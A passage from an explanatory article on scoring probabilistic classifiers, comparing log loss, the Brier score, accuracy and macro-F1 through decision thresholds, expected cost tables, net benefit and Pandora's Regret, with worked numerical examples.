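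The metric used for tuning also affects the rankings. TabBioMed chose each model's settings by ROC-AUC on the two-class tasks, so its log loss rankings compare models that were not tuned for log loss. *TabICL* (2025), which ranks models on 188 datasets by accuracy, AUC and log loss, notes that the competing methods were tuned for accuracy. A model can rank lower on log loss simply because it was tuned for another metric, and retuning it for log loss might restore its rank.

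*TabICLv2* (2026) reports a similar split on the two-class datasets in another collection. TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 nearly tied on accuracy, with average ranks of 4.98 and 4.82, but TabICLv2 was ahead on log loss, with 2.83 against 3.78. The paper comes from TabICLv2's developers, who have an obvious interest in that result, but TabBioMed independently found the model ahead on log loss.

### A reversal that comes from zeros

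Some reversals are too large for noise to explain. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared a decision tree with a random forest on Car Evaluation, a four-class dataset. The tree had higher average accuracy than the forest (0.9167 against 0.9039) but much worse log loss (3.0035 against 0.3350).

The worst-case check shows that the tree's log loss is very nearly its error rate times a constant set by the software. If the tree gives the true class a probability of zero every time it is wrong, and the software clips at scikit-learn's floor for 64-bit numbers, each error has a log loss of 36.04. Multiplying that by the tree's error rate of 0.0833 gives 3.00.

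The reversal holds unless the floor is above about 0.018. With a floor of 0.00001, the tree's log loss would be about 0.96, still nearly three times the forest's. Smoothing the tree's counts, as described earlier, would make the log loss comparison fairer.

### Comparisons where the metrics mostly agree

Astronomers compared log loss and the Brier score before running a public competition to classify objects in the sky by how their brightness changes. In *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-Series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*, Malz, Hložek and colleagues (2018) built mock classifiers for a million objects in 13 classes and gave each classifier a deliberate fault. For example, one was too uncertain, and a second merged one class into another. The two metrics ranked these faults in the same order of severity.

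They then scored ten real classifiers on an older supernova dataset with three types. Both scores gave the same first, second, third and last places, but fourth and fifth swapped, as did sixth and seventh, and eighth and ninth. Three of the 45 pairs of classifiers were therefore in opposite order.

At least one of the three swaps involved a clear difference in scores. The classifiers in fourth and fifth place on log loss were nearly tied, at 0.1316 and 0.1321, but those in eighth and ninth scored 0.228 and 0.251, and the Brier score clearly reversed their order, at 0.132 and 0.105. Malz and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't guaranteed to agree. Both scores also reward a classifier that does well on the most common class and badly on the rest, which was a weakness for this competition, so the organisers chose a log loss with a separate weight for each class.

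Scores computed from predicted labels can agree even more closely. *CANN* (2026) ranked seven methods for classifying viruses by accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and macro-averaged precision. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.989 on one dataset and 0.980 on another. The rankings were also nearly the same from one dataset to the next, which suggests that the gaps between methods were too large for the choice of metric to change their order much. The study used no probability scores, so its results don't show how log loss would rank the methods.

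*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) reports the opposite result. It compares five classifiers on 593 music clips, each tagged with one or more of six emotions, using macro-F1, the Brier score, AUC and nDCG, which measures how high a classifier ranks each clip's correct tags. No two metrics ranked the classifiers in the same order. Gradient-boosted trees were last on the Brier score but third on AUC, and logistic regression was last on macro-F1 and AUC but third on nDCG.

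The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A neural network with recalibrated probabilities came first on macro-F1, the Brier score and AUC, and a close second on nDCG, with 0.7339 against 0.7343. The test set had only 178 clips from a single random split, and the random forest's position on nDCG changed with the rule for breaking ties. Prati and Johari say that readers should conclude only that the orderings differ, and not rely on the individual positions. The clips can also have several tags, so the result doesn't transfer directly to problems with one true class per case. Log loss wasn't among the ranked metrics.

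Neither Ferri and colleagues nor TabBioMed counts how often the winner changes between accuracy, macro-F1, the Brier score and log loss on multiclass data. A team can measure this for its own classifiers by counting the pairs that two metrics rank in opposite order. In the four-classifier example, log loss and the Brier score rank one of the six pairs in opposite order, while log loss and macro-F1 do so for all six. The team should first set aside any pair whose paired interval for the difference includes zero on either metric, since its order could change with another test set.

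## Which decisions each score takes for granted

Choosing a score partly means guessing what decisions people will use the forecasts to make. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy each match the average loss from a particular kind of decision. This is easiest to see with two classes.

### One decision and its threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treatment costs 200, and leaving the disease untreated costs 1,000. If the probability of disease is x, not treating costs 1,000x on average, so the doctor should treat when x is above 0.2. This threshold, c, is the cost of treatment divided by the cost of leaving the disease untreated.

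A doctor who knew the truth would avoid two kinds of waste. Treating a healthy patient wastes 200. Missing a sick patient wastes 800, because treatment would have cost 200 anyway. Dividing both by 1,000 gives c and 1 − c, so the loss on one case is

- c if the user acts (x > c) and the event does not happen
- 1 − c if the user does not act (x ≤ c) and the event happens
- 0 otherwise

A low threshold c means a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At c = 0.2 it is 4 times as bad, and at c = 0.01 it is 99 times as bad.

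For any threshold, this loss is a proper score. If the true probability is q, acting gives an average loss of (1 − q)c and not acting gives q(1 − c), so acting is better exactly when q is above c. An honest forecast therefore always leads to the better action. Like accuracy, the loss is not strictly proper.

### Scores as averages over thresholds

Different users have different costs, and so different thresholds. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper score for two classes is a weighted average of the losses above. If w(c) is the weight on threshold c, then

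score = ∫ w(c) × (loss at threshold c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

When the event happens, only users with thresholds of x or more lose anything, and each loses 1 − c. When it does not happen, only users with thresholds below x lose, and each loses c. With a constant weight of 2, this gives

event happens: ∫ 2(1 − c) dc from x to 1 = (1 − x)²

event does not happen: ∫ 2c dc from 0 to x = x²

This is the two-class Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale, and the sum form doubles both the weight and the score. With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the two integrals become ∫ 1/c dc = −ln x and ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − x), which are the two cases of log loss. Accuracy puts all the weight at c = 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

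Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that log loss weights decision thresholds c uniformly in the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). It therefore gives about the same total weight to thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 (2.2), from 0.9 to 0.99 (2.4) and from 0.99 to 0.999 (2.3). The Brier score gives the first range 4 times as much weight as the second and 44 times as much as the third.

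Two forecasts lead to different decisions only for users whose thresholds lie between them. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, a user with a threshold c between p and q takes the wrong action and loses |q − c| on average. Suppose the truth is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001. The forecast misleads only users for whom a miss is between 99 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The Brier score gives these users 0.9% of its weight, while log loss gives them as much weight as all users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.91 combined.

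Selten, whose axioms lead to the Brier score, considered the weighting in log loss unacceptable. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he objected that it makes giving zero probability to an extremely improbable event "an unforgivable sin".

### When one forecaster is better for everyone

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss against the threshold, which gives a Murphy curve. If the losses are scaled so that an error at c = 0.5 has a loss of 1, the curve's height at 0.5 is the error rate and the area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, that forecaster is better on every proper score and for every user, however the thresholds are weighted.

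They apply this to four sets of daily solar flare forecasts. The curve for the US agency NOAA lies below the Korean Space Weather Agency's throughout, so NOAA's forecasts are better whatever the user's costs. The Korean forecasts have a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193). But their log loss is infinite because they gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Trinity's is 0.587.

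### Users who don't take the probabilities at face value

The averages above assume that each user acts when the forecast exceeds the threshold implied by that user's costs. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) show how much the average loss depends on this assumption. They compare two models, a naive Bayes classifier (A) and a decision tree (B), for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives each model's average loss under three ways of deciding when to act.

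| How users decide | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.5, whatever the costs | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Cut at the threshold their costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Rank the cases, and let the costs set the share to act on | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The first row is each model's error rate, and the second matches the Brier score. Accuracy therefore fits users who all consider every error equally bad, but it also fits users who differ widely in how bad they consider each error and always cut at 0.5. In the third row, users use only the order of the probabilities, and Model A is the better choice because it orders the cases better than B, although its probabilities are worse. Choosing by Brier score would reject A even though A gives the lowest loss in the table.

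### Three or more classes

With K classes, the simplest extension is a separate decision for each class about whether to flag it. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) analyse this set-up in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. A user flags class k when p(k) is above a threshold c, loses c for flagging a wrong class and loses 1 − c for failing to flag the true one. Integrating these losses over c from 0 to 1, with a constant weight of 2 for every class, gives p(k)² for each wrong class and (1 − p(y))² for the true class. These terms add up to the Brier score in its sum form.

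For log loss the weight is 1/c. Flores and colleagues give a short derivation in *Pandora's Regret*, using treatments instead of flags. Treating class k costs c whether or not it is the true class, failing to treat the true class costs 1, and the user treats every class whose probability is above its cost. Write t for p(y). Then

true class: ∫ c × (1/c) dc from 0 to t, plus ∫ 1 × (1/c) dc from t to 1 = t − ln t

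each competitor: ∫ c × (1/c) dc from 0 to p(k) = p(k)

The probabilities sum to 1, so the total is 1 − ln t, which is log loss plus 1. Even a perfect forecast has a total of 1, because the true class still needs treatment. Schneider and colleagues count only avoidable losses, as in the two-class case, and get log loss exactly.

The derivation also shows why log loss is local. Needless treatments add a total of 1 − t to the loss, however the forecast divides that probability among the wrong classes. Under the Brier score, each wrong class k adds p(k)², so the division matters.

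These weights agree with the two-class ones. With two classes, a threshold of c for flagging class 2 is the same as a threshold of 1 − c for class 1, so the log loss weights add up to 1/c + 1/(1 − c) = 1/(c(1 − c)).

This shows whom a bad forecast hurts. In an earlier example, the true probabilities were (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the two forecasts were X = (0.90, 0.09999, 0.00001) and Y = (0.80, 0.17, 0.03). Log loss ranked Y first and the Brier score ranked X first. The table divides each excess loss among the three decisions.

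| Forecast and class | Thresholds of the users it misleads | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, class 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| X, class 2 | 0.09 to 0.09999 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| X, class 3 | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0591 | 0.0001 |
| Y, class 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.0060 | 0.0100 |
| Y, class 2 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.0228 | 0.0064 |
| Y, class 3 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.0090 | 0.0004 |

X has a worse log loss than Y almost entirely because log loss counts users who would act on class 3 at a probability below 1%. If class 3 is a fatal disease with a cheap treatment, such users exist and Y is the better forecast. If nobody would act on a probability that small, X is better.

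### More than one set of decisions can produce the same score

Flores and colleagues also derive log loss from a different problem, in which the user considers the classes one at a time in a fixed order. At each step the user compares the threshold c with the class's share of the remaining probability, and the weight on c is 1/(c(1 − c)). Take the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with class 2 as the true class. If the user considers class 1 first, that step adds a loss of −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.693. Class 2 then has 0.3 of the remaining 0.5, or 0.6, and adds −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The sum is 1.204, which is −ln 0.3. Starting with class 3 gives 0.223 + 0.981, the same total.

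Log loss equals the total loss from K simultaneous decisions under one weight, and from a fixed-order search under another. So with three or more classes, any claim about the beliefs a score implies depends on which decisions we choose to describe that score.

A general multiclass score may have no simple description of this kind. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Vernet, Williamson and Reid) proves that Schervish's result doesn't extend beyond two classes. With two classes, a family of basic losses indexed by a single number c generates every proper score. With three or more, there are so many losses that can't be split into simpler ones that no small family generates every proper score. It is still true that for any set of decisions, if users act optimally on the forecasts, their average loss is a proper score.

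Separate yes-or-no decisions can't reproduce accuracy when there are three or more classes. The user must pick exactly one label, so the decision depends on how the probabilities compare with each other, not on whether each one passes a fixed threshold. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) obtains the error rate as the limit of a family of proper scores that don't reduce to comparisons between pairs of classes either.

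### What accuracy and macro-F1 assume

Accuracy assumes that the user makes one choice per case, can't abstain or order another test, and finds every error equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with prostate cancer, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. A threshold of 0.5 treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death for every patient. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers at two of them, ICML and FAccT, reported accuracy for binary classifiers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

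Macro-F1 doesn't correspond to any fixed table of costs, because the labels that maximize it for one case depend on the rest of the test set. For a single positive class, the best probability threshold is half the best achievable F1, so if the best F1 is 0.2, a miss counts as 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If a better model raises the best F1 to 0.8, the threshold becomes 0.4 and a miss counts as only 1.5 times as bad, even though the patients' interests haven't changed. Flores and colleagues object that these costs come from the classifier's own error counts and have no clinical basis.

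### Decision-alignment

Schneider and colleagues turn this way of reading scores into a test. They start with a family of decisions, such as whether to act at each possible threshold. A metric is decision-aligned with that family if the decisions can be weighted so that, on every test set, the metric is a strictly increasing function of the weighted average loss. Equivalently, the metric ranks any two classifiers as the weighted average loss does, including ties.

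Log loss, the Brier score and the error rate all fit yes-or-no decisions with two classes. The error rate is a proper score, so its fit follows from Schervish's theorem. Schneider and colleagues instead say that accuracy fits "rather by coincidence than by principle", because they don't consider it a proper score.

No weighting of decisions produces expected calibration error (ECE). When each patient has a separate decision, changing one patient's forecast affects only that patient's loss, so whether the change is an improvement can't depend on anyone else's forecast, but under ECE it can. Suppose two patients have forecasts in the 0.4 to 0.6 bin and only the first has the disease, so the observed rate is 50%. Raising the first patient's forecast within the bin then lowers ECE only if it brings the average of the two forecasts closer to 0.5.

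| Forecast for patient 2 | ECE if patient 1 gets 0.45 | ECE if patient 1 gets 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |

Patient 1 is sick, so a forecast of 0.55 is at least as good as 0.45 for every user, and better for users whose thresholds fall between the two. But ECE gives 0.45 the better score when patient 2's forecast is 0.55. The same argument rules out macro-F1 with three or more classes, because the other cases determine which of two wrong labels lowers the score less.

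A score that passes the test for one family of decisions may fail it for another. Suppose a hospital gives its k beds to the k patients with the highest predicted risk, so whether one patient gets a bed depends on the other patients' predicted risks. Schneider and colleagues prove that log loss, the Brier score and accuracy are not aligned with the share of those k patients who turn out to be sick. If no patient in the test set is sick, that share is zero whichever patients are selected, but the three metrics still vary with the forecasts.

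The test also means little unless the family of decisions is realistic because, as Schneider and colleagues note, any proper score is aligned with a family built from the score itself.

### Are the default weights "pathological"?

For yes-or-no decisions, Schneider and colleagues call the weights that the usual scores give to decision thresholds "pathological". Accuracy puts all its weight on a single threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which they consider uninformative. Log loss gives unlimited weight to thresholds near 0 or 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm and a user can always act or never act. They argue that misses often do much more harm than false alarms, whereas the Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 0.5, where false alarms are the more harmful error.

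In a related criticism, Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would use. If doctors order a biopsy at a risk somewhere between 5% and 20%, only 15% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues accept the point but would still average, but only over the plausible range.

These criticisms are strongest when someone knows roughly how people will use the forecasts. They are weaker for a public benchmark or a general-purpose model, whose developers can't know the users' error costs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest assuming a uniform spread of costs in that situation. Flores, Schiff and colleagues recommend the Brier score or log loss when decisions are independent and the threshold is uncertain, which they consider the most common case. A uniform weight describes any particular clinic poorly, but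 a benchmark serves many users, and weights tailored to one would suit the others badly.

The criticism of log loss also depends on how often extreme thresholds matter. If 0.5% of the people in a screening programme have a cancer and doctors investigate at a risk of 1%, the threshold is extreme, but investigating everyone and investigating no one are both poor policies. Log loss gives such thresholds enough weight, while the Brier score gives them almost none.

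The weight that log loss gives to thresholds grows without limit near 0 and 1, but this has little effect on ordinary forecasts because the losses at those thresholds are small. For a calibrated forecast of 0.3, thresholds below 0.05 or above 0.95 account for 8% of the expected log loss and 1% of the expected Brier score. They dominate the log loss only when a forecast is close to 0 or 1 and turns out to be wrong.

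With three or more classes, log loss fits Schneider and colleagues' own premise about misses better than the Brier score does. Log loss weights each class's decision threshold c by 1/c, which is 100 at a threshold of 0.01 and about 1 at 0.99. It therefore gives most weight to users for whom missing a class is worse than flagging it needlessly, while the Brier score weights both thresholds equally.

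Before arguing about weights, an evaluator can check whether they affect the ranking by drawing a Murphy curve for each class, treating that class as the event and all the others as the non-event. If one classifier's curves are lower for every class, it wins on log loss, the Brier score and any other weighting of these separate decisions. If the curves cross, the crossing points show which users would prefer which classifier. Even if the curves never cross, accuracy and macro-F1 may still rank the classifiers differently, because those scores depend on choosing a single label.

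## Scoring classifiers by the cost of their decisions

Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy each average over decisions that a forecast's users may never face. If the users can say roughly what they will do with the forecast and how bad each mistake would be, an evaluator can score their decisions directly by expected cost, the average cost of the actions that a classifier's forecasts lead to.

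### From a cost table to a score

The procedure has six steps.

1. List the possible actions. They need not match the classes. In an example from Ferrer, a doctor with a brain scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.
2. Fill in a table with the cost of each action for each true class, preferably with people who know the application.
3. For each case, multiply each action's costs by the predicted probabilities, add them up, and choose the action with the lowest total.
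4. Look up what that action costs given the true class, and average these realised costs over the test set.
5. Divide by the average cost of the best constant action, the one that would cost least if the user took it for every case.
6. Repeat with other plausible costs and class frequencies.

Suppose there are three classes, missing class 3 costs 10, and any other error costs 1. The user can also refer a case to a specialist at a cost of 0.5. The forecast is (0.75, 0.05, 0.20).

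| Action | Cost if class 1 | Cost if class 2 | Cost if class 3 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose class 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.05 |
| Choose class 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.75 |
| Choose class 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Class 1 is the most likely class, but choosing it costs 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.05 on average. Choosing class 3 costs 0.80, so it is the best label, but referring the case costs even less. Clearer forecasts don't need a referral. Choosing class 1 costs 0.12 for (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), and choosing class 3 costs 0.15 for (0.10, 0.05, 0.85).

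If every error costs 1 and a referral costs r, the rule is to refer a case when its top probability is below 1 − r. Accuracy cannot score a classifier that refers cases, and accuracy on the answered cases alone rewards a classifier for referring the hard ones. Suppose one classifier answers 60 of 100 cases with two errors and refers the other 40, while another answers all 100 with 12 errors. The first is 97% accurate on its answered cases and the second is 88% accurate, but their costs are 40r + 2 and 12. The first is better only if a referral costs less than a quarter as much as an error.

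### The best constant action as a baseline

Ferrer's normalised cost divides a classifier's average cost by that of the best constant action, which serves as the baseline, as the class-frequency forecast does for log loss and the Brier score. If the class shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the table above gives an average cost of 1.1 for always choosing class 1, 0.9 for always choosing class 3, and 0.5 for always referring. Always referring is therefore the baseline, and a classifier with an average cost of 0.3 has a normalised cost of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

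A normalised cost above 1 means the user would do better to ignore the classifier. Ferrer points out that this shouldn't happen if the decisions are optimal for the costs. When it does, either the decision rule is wrong or the probabilities are poorly calibrated, and a developer can often fix either problem without retraining the model.

With two classes and no referral, the costs and class frequencies reduce to a single ratio, (false-alarm cost × share of negatives) / (miss cost × share of positives). At fixed error rates, a classifier has the same normalised cost for a disease that affects 1% of patients, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as for one that affects half of them, where the two errors are equally bad. An evaluator can vary this ratio instead of several costs and frequencies.

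Cost tables are harder to fill in for multiclass problems because K classes have K(K − 1) kinds of error, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) names this quadratic growth as an obstacle to extending cost-sensitive methods beyond two classes. In practice, a few cost levels are often enough, such as one for missing a dangerous class and one for every other error.

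Expected cost is uncommon in machine learning, but Ferrer notes that researchers in speaker verification and language recognition use it routinely, as does the US standards agency NIST in the evaluations it runs in those fields.

### The break-even cost between two classifiers

An evaluator often doesn't need an exact cost table to compare two classifiers. In the earlier example with four winners, the test set had 80 cases of class A and 10 each of the rare classes B and C. Classifier 1 had the best accuracy and Classifier 4 the best macro-F1. Suppose that missing a rare case costs w, and labelling an A case as rare costs 1.

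Classifier 1 misses 12 rare cases and raises no false alarms, so its cost is 12w per 100 cases. Classifier 4 misses 2 and raises 12 false alarms, so its cost is 12 + 2w. The costs are equal when w = 1.2.

| w | Classifier 1 | Classifier 4 | Best constant action | Normalised, Classifier 1 | Normalised, Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
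| 5 | 60 | 22 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 240 | 52 | 280 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 600 | 112 | 580 | 1.03 | 0.19 |

The best constant action is to call every case A when w is below 8 and every case B when w is above 8. Above w = 40, Classifier 1's labels are worse than calling every case B. A team can use this table without agreeing on w. People who disagree about whether a missed case is 5 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm can still agree on Classifier 4. The choice between the two classifiers is in doubt only if someone thinks the two errors are about equally bad.

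Expected cost is an average over cases, so the paired standard error described earlier applies to it. At w = 5, Classifier 1's average cost per case is 0.38 higher than Classifier 4's. If Classifier 4 finds every rare case that Classifier 1 finds, the standard error of this difference is 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69. High costs on a few cases widen the interval, just as a few very low probabilities do for log loss.

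### Using the forecasts instead of the labels

In the table above, each classifier's label is its most probable class. Step 3 of the procedure uses the probabilities instead, which changes the ranking. The costs below are for 100 cases with w = 5.

| Classifier | Most probable class | Action with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | 85 |

Classifier 2 gave the true class a probability of 0.35 on each rare case it missed. At w = 5, that is enough to give the rare label the lower expected cost, so the classifier's only remaining errors are its two false alarms. As with the earlier labelling rule, the improvement is this large only because the forecasts are invented.

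Classifier 4 gets much worse because its probabilities are too low for the classes it predicts. It gives every case it labels A the forecast (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). Labeling such a case A has an expected cost of 0.40 × 5 = 2, while labeling it B has an expected cost of 0.60 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.6. The rule therefore relabels all 70 of these cases as B, although 68 belong to A. After recalibration, the forecast for these cases is (0.971, 0.014, 0.014), the rule keeps the original labels, and the cost returns to 22.

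A classifier needs good calibration only where calibration affects a decision. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that a two-class forecast supports the right choice at a threshold c as long as it puts each case on the correct side of c, even though the probabilities can be badly wrong otherwise. If the costs or class frequencies may change, the probabilities must be well calibrated over a wider range.

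### Adjusting for class frequencies

Test sets often contain a larger share of rare cases than the data the classifier will be used on. Expected cost can allow for this without resampling. Ferrer writes it as a sum over the true classes, where each term is the class's share of the data times the average cost of the actions taken on that class. The evaluator can then replace the test set's shares with those expected in use.

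Suppose B and C each make up 1% of cases when the classifiers are used, instead of 10%. Classifier 1 still misses 60% of rare cases, so it costs 1.2w per 100 cases. Classifier 4 misses 10% of them and mislabels 15% of A cases, so it costs 14.7 + 0.2w. The break-even value of w rises from 1.2 to 14.7. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Classifier 1 is therefore better, even for someone who cares about rare classes.

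The forecasts need the same correction before anyone acts on them. The usual method multiplies each probability by its class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the shares change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the forecast (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) becomes about (0.974, 0.005, 0.021). Under the first cost table, the expected cost is now 0.22 for choosing class 1 and 0.98 for choosing class 3, so the best action changes.

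This correction assumes that cases of each class look the same in both settings and only the class frequencies differ. Flores, Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable when a disease causes the observed features, but not when the features predict a future event. Since the class frequencies where the classifier will be used are rarely known exactly, they recommend averaging the score over a plausible range.

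### Net benefit

Medical researchers often use a two-class version of expected cost called net benefit. If a doctor would treat patients whose risk exceeds a threshold t, then

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of treating a healthy patient relative to the benefit of treating a sick one. At a threshold of t = 10%, it is 1/9.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick. At a threshold of 10%, a model flags 80 sick patients and 180 healthy ones, so its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060. That is worth as much as finding 60 sick patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and so does treating everybody at this threshold. Now suppose the model flags 92 sick patients and 380 healthy ones at a threshold of 5%. Its net benefit is 0.072, but treating everybody now has a net benefit of 0.053, so the model adds less than it did at 10%.

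Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. A model is useful at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines.

At any one threshold, net benefit and expected cost rank models on the same data in the same order. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always marks a useless system, whereas the net benefit of such a system depends on the threshold and the disease's frequency. In the example, the normalised cost at 10% is 0.4.

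### Choosing a metric to fit the decision

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers mostly report metrics for decisions that people rarely face. Their guide to choosing a metric for two-class problems depends on two questions.

| | Each case decided separately | A fixed number of cases to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top k |
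| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC |

They consider the lower-left cell the most common in practice, but accuracy and AUC, the most used metrics in their survey of conference papers, belong in other cells. AUC was the most popular metric at CHIL, the only healthcare conference in the survey.

The guide doesn't cover users who can't name one threshold but can rule out most of them. For these users, Flores, Schiff and colleagues average the loss over a limited range of thresholds, from a to b. This average is easy to compute for the two-class Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale.

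1. Replace every forecast below a with a, and every forecast above b with b.
2. Compute the mean squared error of the new forecasts.
3. Do the same for the labels, replacing 0 with a and 1 with b, and compute their mean squared error against the original labels.
4. Subtract the second error from the first and divide by b − a. Up to a constant factor, this is the average loss for users whose thresholds are spread evenly between a and b.

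Suppose users' thresholds range from 5% to 20% and the event happens. The label is replaced by 0.20, which has a squared error of 0.64. A forecast of 0.10 has a squared error of 0.81, so its score is the difference divided by the width of the range, 0.17/0.15 = 1.13. A forecast of 0.30 is also replaced by 0.20 and scores 0, because every user in the range would have acted. The score is proper but not strictly proper, since it treats forecasts of 0.30 and 0.90 alike.

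Doctors use breast cancer risk predictions to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines put the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the boosted-tree models tested on this task was trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

| Score | Two logistic regressions and ordinary boosted trees | Boosted trees trained for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all thresholds | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
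| Log loss, all thresholds | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The specially trained model was clearly the worst on the ordinary scores and the best over the range that matters for this treatment. Small changes to the limits of that range didn't affect the ranking. But the model's forecasts suit only this decision, and a hospital making a decision with a threshold of 30% would be better off with one of the other models.

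Flores, Schiff and colleagues leave the multiclass version to future work. One could extend it by applying the same calculation to each class against the rest, with a range of thresholds for each class. This works if the user makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each class, but a full cost table is more suitable if the user must choose one action from several.

### Testing the classes in turn

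Some users test one possible class after another until they find the right one, instead of choosing a single label or making a separate decision about each class. Doctors work through diagnoses this way, and engineers work through faults. A wrong first guess then wastes only one test, but the order of the remaining classes matters.

The user should test classes in decreasing order of probability divided by test cost. For classes k and j with test costs c(k) and c(j), testing k first costs c(k) + (1 − p(k))c(j) on average, because the second test is needed only if the first finds nothing. Testing j first costs c(j) + (1 − p(j))c(k) on average. The first total is lower when p(k)/c(k) is greater than p(j)/c(j).

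Suppose the forecast is (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) and the tests for the three classes cost 100, 10 and 20. The ratios of probability to cost are 0.0075, 0.005 and 0.01, so the best order is class 3, class 1, class 2. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.80 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 100.5, compared with 105.5 for testing in order of probability.

Someone comparing classifiers for many clinics won't know each clinic's test costs. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues therefore average over them, drawing each test cost independently and evenly between 0 and 1. A competitor j wastes money only if the user tests it before the true class y. That happens when its cost is below c(y)/r, where r = p(y)/p(j). For r above 1, the average waste is

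E[c(j) if c(j) < c(y)/r] = ∫ x²/(2r²) dx = 1/(6r²), for x from 0 to 1

For r of 1 or less, the same calculation gives (3 − 2r)/6. Multiplying both by 6 gives the loss for one competitor:

L(r) = 3 − 2r if r ≤ 1, and 1/r² if r > 1

Pandora's Regret = Σ L(p(y)/p(j)) / (3(K − 1)), summing over the competitors

The name comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's "Pandora problem" of opening boxes in the best order. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. It is strictly proper, because any error in the ratio of two probabilities leads to the wrong testing order for some pair of test costs.

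### How Pandora's Regret treats competitors

Suppose there are three classes and a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.7 can all go to one other class or be split evenly between the other two.

| Competitors | Pandora's Regret | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.357 | 0.980 | 1.204 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.429 | 0.735 | 1.204 |

Pandora's Regret ranks the first forecast higher, the Brier score ranks the second higher, and log loss scores them equally. When all tests cost the same, for example, the first forecast leads to one wasted test, because only one competitor is ahead of the true class, and the second leads to two. The Brier score penalises the first forecast for being so confident in a wrong class, but a user who tests the classes in turn rules that class out with one test.

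The two scores agree when the true class leads. If the true class has probability 0.6, Pandora's Regret is 0.074 for competitors at 0.4 and 0, and 0.037 for competitors at 0.2 and 0.2, so it is also lower for the even split. The difference arises because L, as a function of the competitor's probability, curves upwards while the competitor is behind the true class and downwards once it is ahead. The loss changes fastest with the logits when a competitor and the true class are tied.

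If the evaluator knows typical test costs, the score can include them. The evaluator divides each probability by its class's cost before taking ratios, and multiplies each competitor's loss by that competitor's cost. The score remains strictly proper.

The model behind the score assumes that each class has its own test, that tests are always right, and that finding the answer late does no harm beyond requiring extra tests. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues show that errors in the tests can be built into the costs under some independence assumptions. In many clinics, however, one biopsy rules out several diseases at once, and for a fast-moving disease the delay may matter more than the price of the tests.

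### The test on 597 image models

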